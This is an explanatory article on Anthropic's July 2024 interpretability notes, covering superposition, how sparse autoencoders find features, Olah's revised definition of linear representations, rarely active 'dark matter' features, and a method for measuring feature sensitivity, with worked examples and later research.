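# Anthropic's "Circuits Updates – July 2024": linear representations, dark matter and the next hurdles for interpretability

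## What the July 2024 update is and the ideas it builds on

*Circuits Updates – July 2024* is a set of five short research notes by the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained neural network by reverse-engineering the computations inside it. The notes are dated 31 July 2024 in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the team's website. The notes belong to a series that began in May 2023 and had a new instalment in most months of 2024.

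The series is deliberately informal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) opens with a request to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts" for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than like a mature paper. Some of the notes are early strands of larger projects, and others are minor points that the team never expected to write up. The same request appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) and in the October 2026 *Circuits Updates* note by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), so it is not a sign of particular doubt about these five notes.

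The notes are:

- "The Next Five Hurdles", in which Chris Olah lists the problems that still stand between researchers and a mechanistic understanding of neural networks.
- "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", in which Olah separates two claims that the team's earlier definition of linearity had run together.
- "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", in which Olah raises the possibility that most of what a network represents is too rare for current methods to find.
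- "Testing Base Model Quality Using Attention Pivot Tables", in which Nicholas L Turner, Adam Pearce, Trenton Bricken and Adam Jermyn give the details needed to reproduce a result from the team's 2021 paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.
- "Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering", in which Turner, Jermyn and Joshua Batson use Claude to collect texts about a concept and then count how often the matching feature responds.

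The pivot-table note is about attention in very small models and needs little of the background below. Readers of the other four notes need to know what a feature is. For the notes on dark matter and feature sensitivity, they also need to know how a sparse autoencoder finds features.

### From neurons to directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates the list. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. Those numbers must contain whatever information the model carries about the token at that point, such as that it belongs to a French sentence or a line of buggy code, but nobody can tell what that information is by looking at them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et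 al., 2026) still described such vectors as "opaque to a human reader".

Cataloguing the possible vectors one by one is infeasible because the volume of the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers instead have to split the vector into parts that a person can understand separately.

Neurons are the obvious candidates. Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which attention moves information between tokens and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token on its own. Inside the MLP, each number in the vector is a neuron. Each neuron passes separately through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, a neatly organised network might well give each one its own meaning, such as the colour red or a dog's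 snout.

Some neurons do look like that, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that they seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the second neuron is active, we still know very little about the input.

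The alternative is to look for meaningful directions, which need not line up with any neuron. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. Elhage and colleagues turned this intuition into a definition. Each feature (a property of the input that the network represents) has a direction *W*ᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum

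*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

Only this last step, from features to vector, has to be linear. The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the text. A neuron with a clean meaning is then just the special case of a direction that points along one axis. (Olah's note on linearity revises this definition.)

### Superposition

A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, which would be a tight limit for a model that has to represent people, places, grammar, programming languages and much else. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than *n* features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. A high-dimensional space has vastly more of these, but using them causes interference, because when one feature is on, its vector also points slightly along the directions of other features and makes them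 look slightly on as well.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to draw. Its input *x* is a list of five features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* squeezes the list into a vector *h* of just two numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, has to recover all five:

*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′. When five features are on nearly all the time, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When the five are equally important and each is on only 5% of the time, it keeps them all, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

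To see why that works, suppose the five directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is on, at full strength. The network reads the features back by taking the dot product of *h* with each direction, which here is the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours at 72 degrees, and −0.81 for the two directions at 144 degrees. The ReLU alone removes the negative values. A slight negative bias *b* reduces the 0.31s, but it also reduces the value for feature 1, so the trained network makes its vectors a little longer to compensate.

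When features 1 and 3 are on together, the network makes a bad mistake. They lie 144 degrees apart, so their sum points exactly along the direction of feature 2, which is off. The dot products are 0.62 for feature 2 and only 0.19 for each of the two features that are on. But each feature is on only 5% of the time, so two or more of the five are on together in only about 2% of inputs. Because the features are this sparse, these occasional mistakes add less error over the whole training set than permanently leaving out three features would. The ReLU is equally necessary, because without it the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

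A two-dimensional toy model shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. In July 2024, the Anthropic team assumed that superposition was broadly the right explanation. Cammarata reopened the question in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the standard examples.

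### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition makes models hard to read, one might try to train models that don't have it. Bricken and colleagues did try, and went as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons still had mixed meanings. A small calculation explains why. Take a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. So training favours the muddled neuron. (It also follows that a polysemantic neuron is not, on its own, proof of superposition.)

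The remaining option was to take ordinary models apart after training. In the pentagon example, this means working out which of the five features produced the two numbers in *h*. Infinitely many combinations would fit, so the problem is solvable only if one knows that few features are on at once. Even then, the exact version, known as compressed sensing, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

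A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap approximate solution. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, works as follows:

1. Run the language model over a large amount of text, record the activation vector *x* at one chosen layer for each token, and rescale the vectors by a common factor.
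2. Pass *x* through the encoder. For each dictionary entry *i*, the encoder computes *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is a learned vector and *b*ᵢ a learned bias.
3. The resulting numbers *f*₁, *f*₂, … are the sparse code. There are far more of them than there are numbers in *x*, but nearly all of them are zero for any given token.
4. Pass the code through the decoder, which has a learned direction *d*ᵢ for each entry and produces the reconstruction *x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *c* is a learned constant vector.
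5. Adjust all the learned quantities to reduce the loss, averaged over tokens:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps an entry at zero unless activating it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty (Templeton and colleagues used 5). The penalty includes the lengths ‖*d*ᵢ‖ because, without them, training could shrink every *f*ᵢ and stretch every *d*ᵢ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but reduce the penalty almost to zero.

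This loss does not depend on whether an entry means anything to a person, or on what the language model goes on to output. Researchers hope that a dictionary that rebuilds the vectors sparsely will also have entries that match the model's real features. They have to check this separately, by looking at the texts on which an entry fires and by changing its value to see how the model's output responds. They also call the dictionary entries "features", which is convenient but can be a little misleading, since an entry is a guess at a feature.

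Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes, partly because SAEs scale easily to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the language model itself can't use. An SAE is structured much like the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good as they are at picking features out of superposition.

Three quantities describe a trained SAE: its dictionary size (the number of entries), the number of active features per token (a measure of sparsity), and the share of dead features. Dead features are entries that have stopped firing, so they take up space in the dictionary without explaining anything. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

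### The state of the art in July 2024

Two earlier papers had developed the method to its state in July 2024. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how the team behind them has since shifted substantially away from the long-term aim of decomposing whole networks and towards work with a nearer-term use in AI safety.

In the earlier paper, from October 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied about the simplest transformer that nobody could yet explain, which had one layer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. Some of its entries corresponded to recognisable kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, that no single neuron captured. Dead entries were already a problem, so the researchers periodically reset their encoder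 weights to match activation vectors that the dictionary was reconstructing poorly. They also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

No one knew whether any of this would carry over to a full-sized model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They took activation vectors from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, at the middle of the model. Vectors there are shorter than in the MLP layers, so training takes less computing power, and the researchers expected to find abstract concepts at that depth. They judged quality by the training loss because they had no better measure. The loss fell along a fairly smooth power law as they used more computing power, which let them plan the largest run in advance.

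They trained three SAEs. The last column follows from the first two:

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Enlarging the dictionary about eightfold, from about 4 million to about 34 million entries, gave a little over four times as many working features. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

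One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE had trained on text alone. Others responded to neuroscience, tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure, including wormholes. To test these labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels very well. Weaker ones matched less closely, and the bridge feature also responded faintly to similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the scores are weak evidence about a typical feature. The test also covered only places where a feature was active, so it could not detect texts about the Golden Gate Bridge that failed to activate the bridge feature.

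Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete, and they found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to include an entry for it. The decoder formula also limits what the SAE can represent. Each entry contributes one direction multiplied by one strength, so the SAE has to spread a concept with a richer shape, such as the cycle of the days of the week, over several entries.

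## What makes a representation linear

Engels, Michaud and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. The 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues gives each feature a single direction, but a circle needs two dimensions.

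Elhage and colleagues expected neural networks to represent features as directions because most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, which can pick out a direction in one step. Getting information out of a non-linear representation takes several layers. They also knew that features might have more than one dimension and referred readers to an appendix on the subject, but the team never published it.

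### Circles of days and months

Two numbers may describe two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude, for example, may be separate features that vary independently. Dog breeds may be many separate features, if each breed has its own dimension and only one is on at a time. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways. Real data never fit this definition perfectly, so the researchers measured how close each candidate came.

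The researchers found their candidates with SAEs. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many entries that point in similar directions, because the sparsity penalty is lower for activating one well-placed entry than for combining two. So they grouped the entries by the angles between them, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. All three groups ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

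To see whether models use the circles, the researchers wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation vector at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then moved the point to another day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this pushed the output towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire layer did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answers depended mainly on the point's angle. This is good evidence that the models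 partly rely on the circle in these tasks, but it doesn't show that such features are common. The researchers found few others they could interpret, and didn't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

### Two claims in one definition

Olah replied in Anthropic's July 2024 notes that the old definition had run together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The circles contradict only the claim about dimension. Olah's new definition drops that claim and calls a representation linear if it meets two conditions:

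- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their vectors add up.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

Olah thought linearity was a much deeper property than one-dimensionality. If some features turn out to have several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change. If features don't add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board", because questions such as how to think about a network's weights are open again. When features do add and scale, a researcher can work out what a weight matrix *M* does to each one separately and add up the results, because *M*(*a* + *b*) = *Ma* + *Mb* and *M*(2*a*) = 2*Ma*. This works whether *a* is a point on a circle or a multiple of a fixed direction. Without linearity, what the matrix does to a feature could depend on everything else in the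 vector.

Olah also considered a third condition, that features be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity from the activation vector, with some noise. Olah wasn't sure how to formalise this or whether it belonged in the definition.

Engels and colleagues originally called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* and added "One-Dimensionally" to the title later. In the final version, they credit the discussion that followed the first, including Olah's note, with producing a consensus on the two-part hypothesis. They also say that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Olah probably influenced the new title, but the paper doesn't give a reason for the change.

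### The weekday circle, worked through

Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day another 51.4 degrees round. Let *c*, between 0 and 1, be the model's confidence about the day. Add an unrelated feature, say that the text is in French, with strength *t* and a direction at right angles to the circle. The activation vector for a day at angle θ is then

*h* = *c*(cos θ, sin θ, 0) + *t*(0, 0, 1)

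A fully confident Tuesday in a text with a French strength of 0.5 gives (0.62, 0.78, 0.5). The first two numbers are the same as they would be without any French, so composition as addition holds. If the confidence drops to 0.5, they become 0.31 and 0.39, which is half the length at the same angle, so intensity as scaling holds too. Moving around the circle changes the day, and moving in or out changes the confidence. (If lower confidence made Tuesday drift towards Wednesday, the representation would fail.)

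In the circles that Engels and colleagues found, distance from the centre roughly reflected intensity. They thought the shape was best described as a cone, which is what a circle sweeps out when all its points shrink towards zero together.

The third condition is harder to meet. A natural probe for Monday, that is, a linear function meant to detect it, is the dot product with Monday's vector. At full confidence it gives:

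| Day | Angle from Monday | Reading of the Monday probe |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 51° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 103° | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | 154° | −0.90 |

A reading of 0.62 could mean Tuesday with full confidence or Monday with fairly high confidence. A different probe doesn't solve the problem. If we tilt it until it reads zero on Tuesday, it reads 0.78 on Monday and 0.97 on Sunday. A threshold of 0.8 on the original probe would work at full confidence, but it would miss Monday at half confidence, which reads 0.5. The model could still identify the day by computing all seven dot products and taking the largest, but that comparison isn't linear. A linear function can read the point's two coordinates perfectly, so whether the circle counts as linearly readable depends on whether we want to read those coordinates or the seven days.

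### One feature or many

Much of the older evidence for linear representations came from probing or from steering, where researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Olah mentions the exchange between Kenneth Li and Neel Nanda, who both studied how a model trained on the board game Othello represents the board. Such results are usually described in terms of directions, so they might seem not to count as evidence once features can be circles.

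Features arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week, still count as linear because each point on the circle defines a ray from zero. Every point on Monday's ray represents Monday at some intensity, so the ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature. A researcher looking specifically for Monday will find a direction for it whether or not the days form a circle. Steering also works, but the result depends on which day is already represented. Adding Monday's vector to an equally strong Tuesday vector gives a vector pointing halfway between the two days, and adding more of Monday's vector moves the result closer to Monday. Adding Monday's vector to an equally strong Thursday vector nearly cancels both, leaving a weak vector that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The addition condition therefore applies to different features, not to two values of the same feature.

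Olah accepted that if every ray behaves like a feature, it is probably always possible to describe a multidimensional feature as many one-dimensional ones. But a circle has infinitely many rays, and nothing about the circle itself singles out seven of them for the days of the week. Olah suggested continuity as a test. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, one multidimensional feature is the more natural description.

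Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral 7B, using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase for each day lay towards the previous day, and the late phrase towards the next. Without such phrases, though, the points mostly clustered at the seven corners, with gaps between them.

### A curve for counting characters

A quantity with many more values makes a better test. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers averaged its activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a long, twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. The position along the curve gives the count and the length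 of the vector gives the model's confidence, as in Olah's definition, which the paper cites.

A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.985), although the counts don't lie on a straight line. So a successful probe is very weak evidence of how many dimensions a feature has.

The curve is also relevant to a warning in Olah's note. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel, but the model may need to tell them apart. Olah suspected that models do this by bending manifolds into more complicated shapes. If so, a researcher who sees a circle in the first few principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) and dismisses the rest as noise may be discarding essential geometry.

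The counting curve needs its extra dimensions for two reasons:

- Resolution. With 150 counts along a single ray, either the largest would need enormous vectors or the gap between 41 and 42 would be too small to detect. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.
- Comparison. The model also has a curve for the line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, so that the dot product peaks when the count is just short of the width. With one-dimensional representations, the dot product would simply multiply the two numbers, and nothing would mark the end of the line.

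Because of the bending, the similarity between the representations of two counts ripples. It falls as the counts get further apart, turns negative, and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by starting with points on a circle in 150 dimensions, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressing them as well as possible into five dimensions. The ripples therefore result from good compression, and smoothing them away would lose resolution.

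When the researchers replaced only the six-dimensional part of the vector with the values for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. This result supports Olah's suspicion, at least for one type of quantity in one model, but it doesn't show whether the 5% of variance outside those six dimensions is noise.

The same curve can also be described with one-dimensional features. Ten dictionary features each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three at a time are enough to reconstruct the curve well. Dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar ranges, so there may be a natural set of rays, a possibility Olah had left open. Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true, but say the discrete one carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks a simple rotation into many interactions between features. But they found the curve only by studying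 the features. Their first attempt, which used probes without features, made no progress.

### Representing a feature and reading it

Elhage and colleagues treated linear readability as a consequence of linear representation. Olah thought that this followed for well-separated one-dimensional features but might not for others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) showed that reading features linearly can require more dimensions than representing them linearly, even when every feature is a single number.

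Suppose a model has *m* possible features, at most *k* of which are active at once, and represents them by adding their vectors. If any decoding method is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing show that about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough to recover every feature to within a small error ε. Garg and colleagues proved that if each feature must be recovered with a single dot product, *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, up to a constant that depends on ε, and at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. Ignoring the logarithms, ten times as many simultaneous features require ten times as many dimensions if any decoding method is allowed, and a hundred times as many if each feature must come from a single dot product.

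To keep the total interference from *k* active features below ε, each one's contribution has to stay below about ε/*k*. Random directions in *d* dimensions typically have dot products of around 1/√*d*, so *d* has to grow with *k*²/ε². The log *m* factor accounts for the pair with the largest dot product among all the features.

Either way, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the superposition hypothesis. But these are worst-case bounds that cover every possible combination of *k* features. A real model that tolerates errors on rare combinations might need fewer dimensions.

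Garg and colleagues also distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. For example, if "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1), the two vectors are only 45 degrees apart, but both features can be read exactly. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, and (0, 1) gives the reverse. Each probe needs to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' representation vectors. The example illustrates Olah's earlier point that nearly orthogonal features are sufficient but not strictly necessary for composition as addition. An SAE's encoder and decoder can therefore have different directions for the same feature without either being wrong.

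So Olah was right to keep readability separate from the other two conditions. But the theorems cover only features that are single numbers, so they don't establish the right condition for a circle or a counting curve.

### Position stored as size

A definition is more useful if something can fail it. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a network that does. They trained GRUs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. All the networks learned the task. The researchers then tried to swap one token in the stored sequence for another by editing the final vector, on three different assumptions about how the network stores it. The table gives the success rates for three of the six sizes they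 tested:

| Numbers in the vector | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | Position stored as size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks use the same direction for a token in every position and encode the position in the size of the vector. With made-up numbers, "cab" might be *c* + 0.1*a* + 0.01*b*. The network reads out the largest component, *c*, and removes it, which leaves *a* as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because the network removes the tokens layer by layer. It needs only 30 directions, one for each token, instead of nearly 300, one for each combination of token and position.

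The vector is still a sum, so it satisfies composition as addition, but it doesn't satisfy intensity as scaling. Shrinking the *a* component tenfold moves *a* from second place to third, rather than making it a weaker *a* in second place.

The last column of the table is weaker evidence for onions than it looks, because the edit based on size also works on large networks that clearly have separate subspaces. The stronger evidence is that the linear edits fail in the small networks. The search method didn't cause this failure, since it found linear subspaces in equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs.

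It's unclear whether large language models do anything similar. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, and they acknowledge that an onion is only good for retrieving items in order. They argue that large models also have to fit a huge number of features into a fairly small vector. But the counting study gives a reason for doubt, because very large differences in vector length cause problems for transformers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stored its counts along a curve instead.

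### Knowledge without a feature

A single onion representation can refute only the claim that *all* representations are linear. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, published within weeks of Olah's note, Smith (2024) distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many of their features as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith thought the evidence for the weak hypothesis was good. Finding more examples of linear features does little to establish the strong one, because researchers were using methods that look for linear features.

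Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, also had a more basic objection, which was that a system's behavior can reflect knowledge that the system doesn't explicitly represent anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero might choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the first came out better on average, but the system may not store that reason anywhere. Similarly, a language model might use a collection of small mechanisms to apply the rule for how a knight moves, without any of them representing the rule. Even an explicit variable may be hard to interpret if, like a loop counter in a program, it corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

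Allowing features to be circles or curves doesn't answer this objection, and Smith made the same point about Olah's broader definition. The objection applies most directly to the inference that if a model can recall a fact, it must have a feature for that fact, and that better tools would eventually find the feature.

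## Features that sparse autoencoders do not find

In "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", the third of Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah argues that if Claude has a separate feature for everything it knows, the SAEs of 2024 were missing nearly all of these features. The same problem is the first of the five hurdles.

An SAE with 13 million features found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops there and about which streets cross. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each one has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, which is more than a billion.

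Olah gave two further hints that sparse autoencoders miss features. Claude could identify Chris Olah, but the team was a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" feature. Models might also have huge numbers of "memorization features", each tied to particular memorised text and so almost never active.

Olah called these rare features dark matter, after the astronomical term for matter that we can't observe directly but whose influence we can see. In this analogy, an SAE is a telescope that picks out the brightest stars first. Rare features could be the vast majority of features, though each matters less because it seldom comes up.

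### Where the 13 million comes from

Olah's figure of 13 million is presumably the number of live features in the largest dictionary from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. But 65% of that dictionary's entries were dead, which leaves about 12 million live features. Olah didn't explain the difference.

One possible reason is that the count depends on how much text one checks. A feature that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not firing in the 10-million-token test for dead features. The test therefore probably counts some very rare features as dead, and a longer one would find more live features. The difference between counts of 12 and 13 million is too small to affect an argument about factors of a hundred.

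### How rare is too rare

Templeton and colleagues had already studied which concepts get a feature. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features that responded most strongly to the last token, and had Sonnet describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description referred specifically to the concept. By this test, the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all and name tens of streets in many.

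The researchers also checked for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 names in each group. They compared the results with how often each name appears in a sample of text similar to the training data. Common names almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of getting a feature when it appeared slightly less than once in *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of live features. That threshold was about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and about once in 12 million for the largest.

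To apply this rule to Olah's example, suppose a neighbourhood comes up once in 12 million tokens and each shop or street in it comes up a hundred times less often, or once in 1.2 billion tokens. A dictionary would then need about 1.2 billion live features to have an even chance of including a feature for any given shop or street.

The computation needed to train an SAE grows faster than its dictionary. If an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, learning a hundred times as many features requires a hundred times as much text. Each token also takes a hundred times as much computation to process, so the total rises 10,000-fold, or more if the share of dead features increases. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training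 Sonnet did, so they concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

Only part of this argument rests on measurement. The researchers counted the live features and measured how coverage depends on frequency. Three other steps are inferences:

- The hundred places per neighbourhood are Olah's guess, though it seems a modest one.
- Claude may not have a separate feature for each place. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, Claude might represent a café by combining features for coffee shops, a neighbourhood and a street.
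- The frequency rule comes from dictionaries with 1 to 12 million live features, and it might not hold for one with a billion. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's own, so it's unclear whether rarity stops the SAE from finding a feature or stops the model from forming one.

The second step is the weakest. It infers that a model has a feature for a fact because it knows that fact, an inference Smith criticised. If Claude mostly uses combinations of features, there may be far fewer than a billion features to find.

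### Larger and more specialised dictionaries

Later work supports the idea that SAEs find common features first. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, with only a few active at a time. They prove that a good dictionary too small to hold the whole set will still contain the most common features, rather than blends of several features. As the dictionary grows, it adds rarer features.

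The theorem's guarantee is weak because it covers a feature only if that feature is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the dictionary's capacity combined. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

The researchers also trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary, and more common features were more likely to persist. Some broad features disappeared in larger dictionaries and returned in still larger ones. These results are encouraging for training larger SAEs, but Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested their predictions on the residual stream of a language model, where Olah's 13 million features came from.

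Frequency can't be the only thing that determines which features an SAE finds, because the result also depends on the random starting point of training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs several times on the same activation vectors with different random starting points. Only 44% to 68% of the features in one run had a close match in another.

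Larger dictionaries might also use their extra entries on features they already represent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as assigning each new entry to the feature where it reduces the loss most. If every feature is a single direction, one entry per feature is enough, so the entries go to features in order of frequency. A feature shaped like a circle or curve can take up many more entries, because dividing it more finely keeps reducing the loss a little. When such a feature is very common, these small reductions can outweigh the benefit of learning a new but rare feature. In one simulation, a single feature of this kind took up so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

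Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs have this problem. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points varied in distance from zero as well as in angle, adding entries soon stopped helping. Under Olah's definition of linearity, a feature's intensity is the length of its vector, so we would expect shapes like these.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs, which train on text from a single subject. This could help because a rare concept may be much more common within its subject. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text, but only within a subject that makes up a thousandth of that text. Within the subject, it appears once in a million tokens, so by the frequency rule a dictionary with a million live features has about an even chance of including it. The proposal also uses a training objective that gives more weight to poorly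 reconstructed examples, so that common concepts don't dominate. Specialised SAEs are useful to a researcher who already knows which subject to examine, such as biological weapons, but much less so for discovering unexpected features in other subjects.

### Features that stay silent

Even when a concept has a feature, the feature may not fire every time the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had mostly measured specificity, how likely the concept is to be present when the feature fires. The last of Anthropic's July notes is about sensitivity, how likely the feature is to fire when the concept is present.

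To measure sensitivity, one needs a fair sample of texts about the concept. If Claude wrote them, the sample might leave out many of the ways in which the concept comes up in practice. Turner, Jermyn and Batson therefore used Claude only to recognise relevant texts:

1. They took 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the four features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had showcased: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.
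2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant the concept was to each snippet, from 0 to 10, after first writing out its reasoning.
3. They kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and ran each through the model, with up to 2,048 tokens of context.
4. They counted a snippet as detected if the feature was active on any of its tokens.

In an earlier check, different versions of Claude had mostly given similar ratings, and the researchers' spot checks agreed with them. Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge were too rare to yield enough snippets. The only evidence of the bridge feature's sensitivity is a small test by Templeton and colleagues, in which it was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

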